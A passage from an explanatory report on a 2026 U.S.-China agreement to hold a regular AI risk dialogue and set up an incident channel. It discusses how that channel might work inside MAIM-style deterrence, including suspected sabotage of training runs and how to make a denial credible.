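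After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

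The military agreement may be more useful than the AI channel if bombers or ships start moving. The AI channel could help with the ambiguous lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. For example, if a Chinese training run failed suspiciously, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. But Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither announcement set a red line for AI development.

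In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two militaries' existing agreement on safety at sea. They find that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The dialogue could start narrowly, with advance notice of exercises that might look like preparation for an attack on data centers.

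Talking can't settle every suspicion, because a government that had sabotaged a training run would deny it over the hotline just as an innocent one would. To be believed, an innocent government would have to do something a guilty one would avoid, such as share technical evidence that investigators could check.
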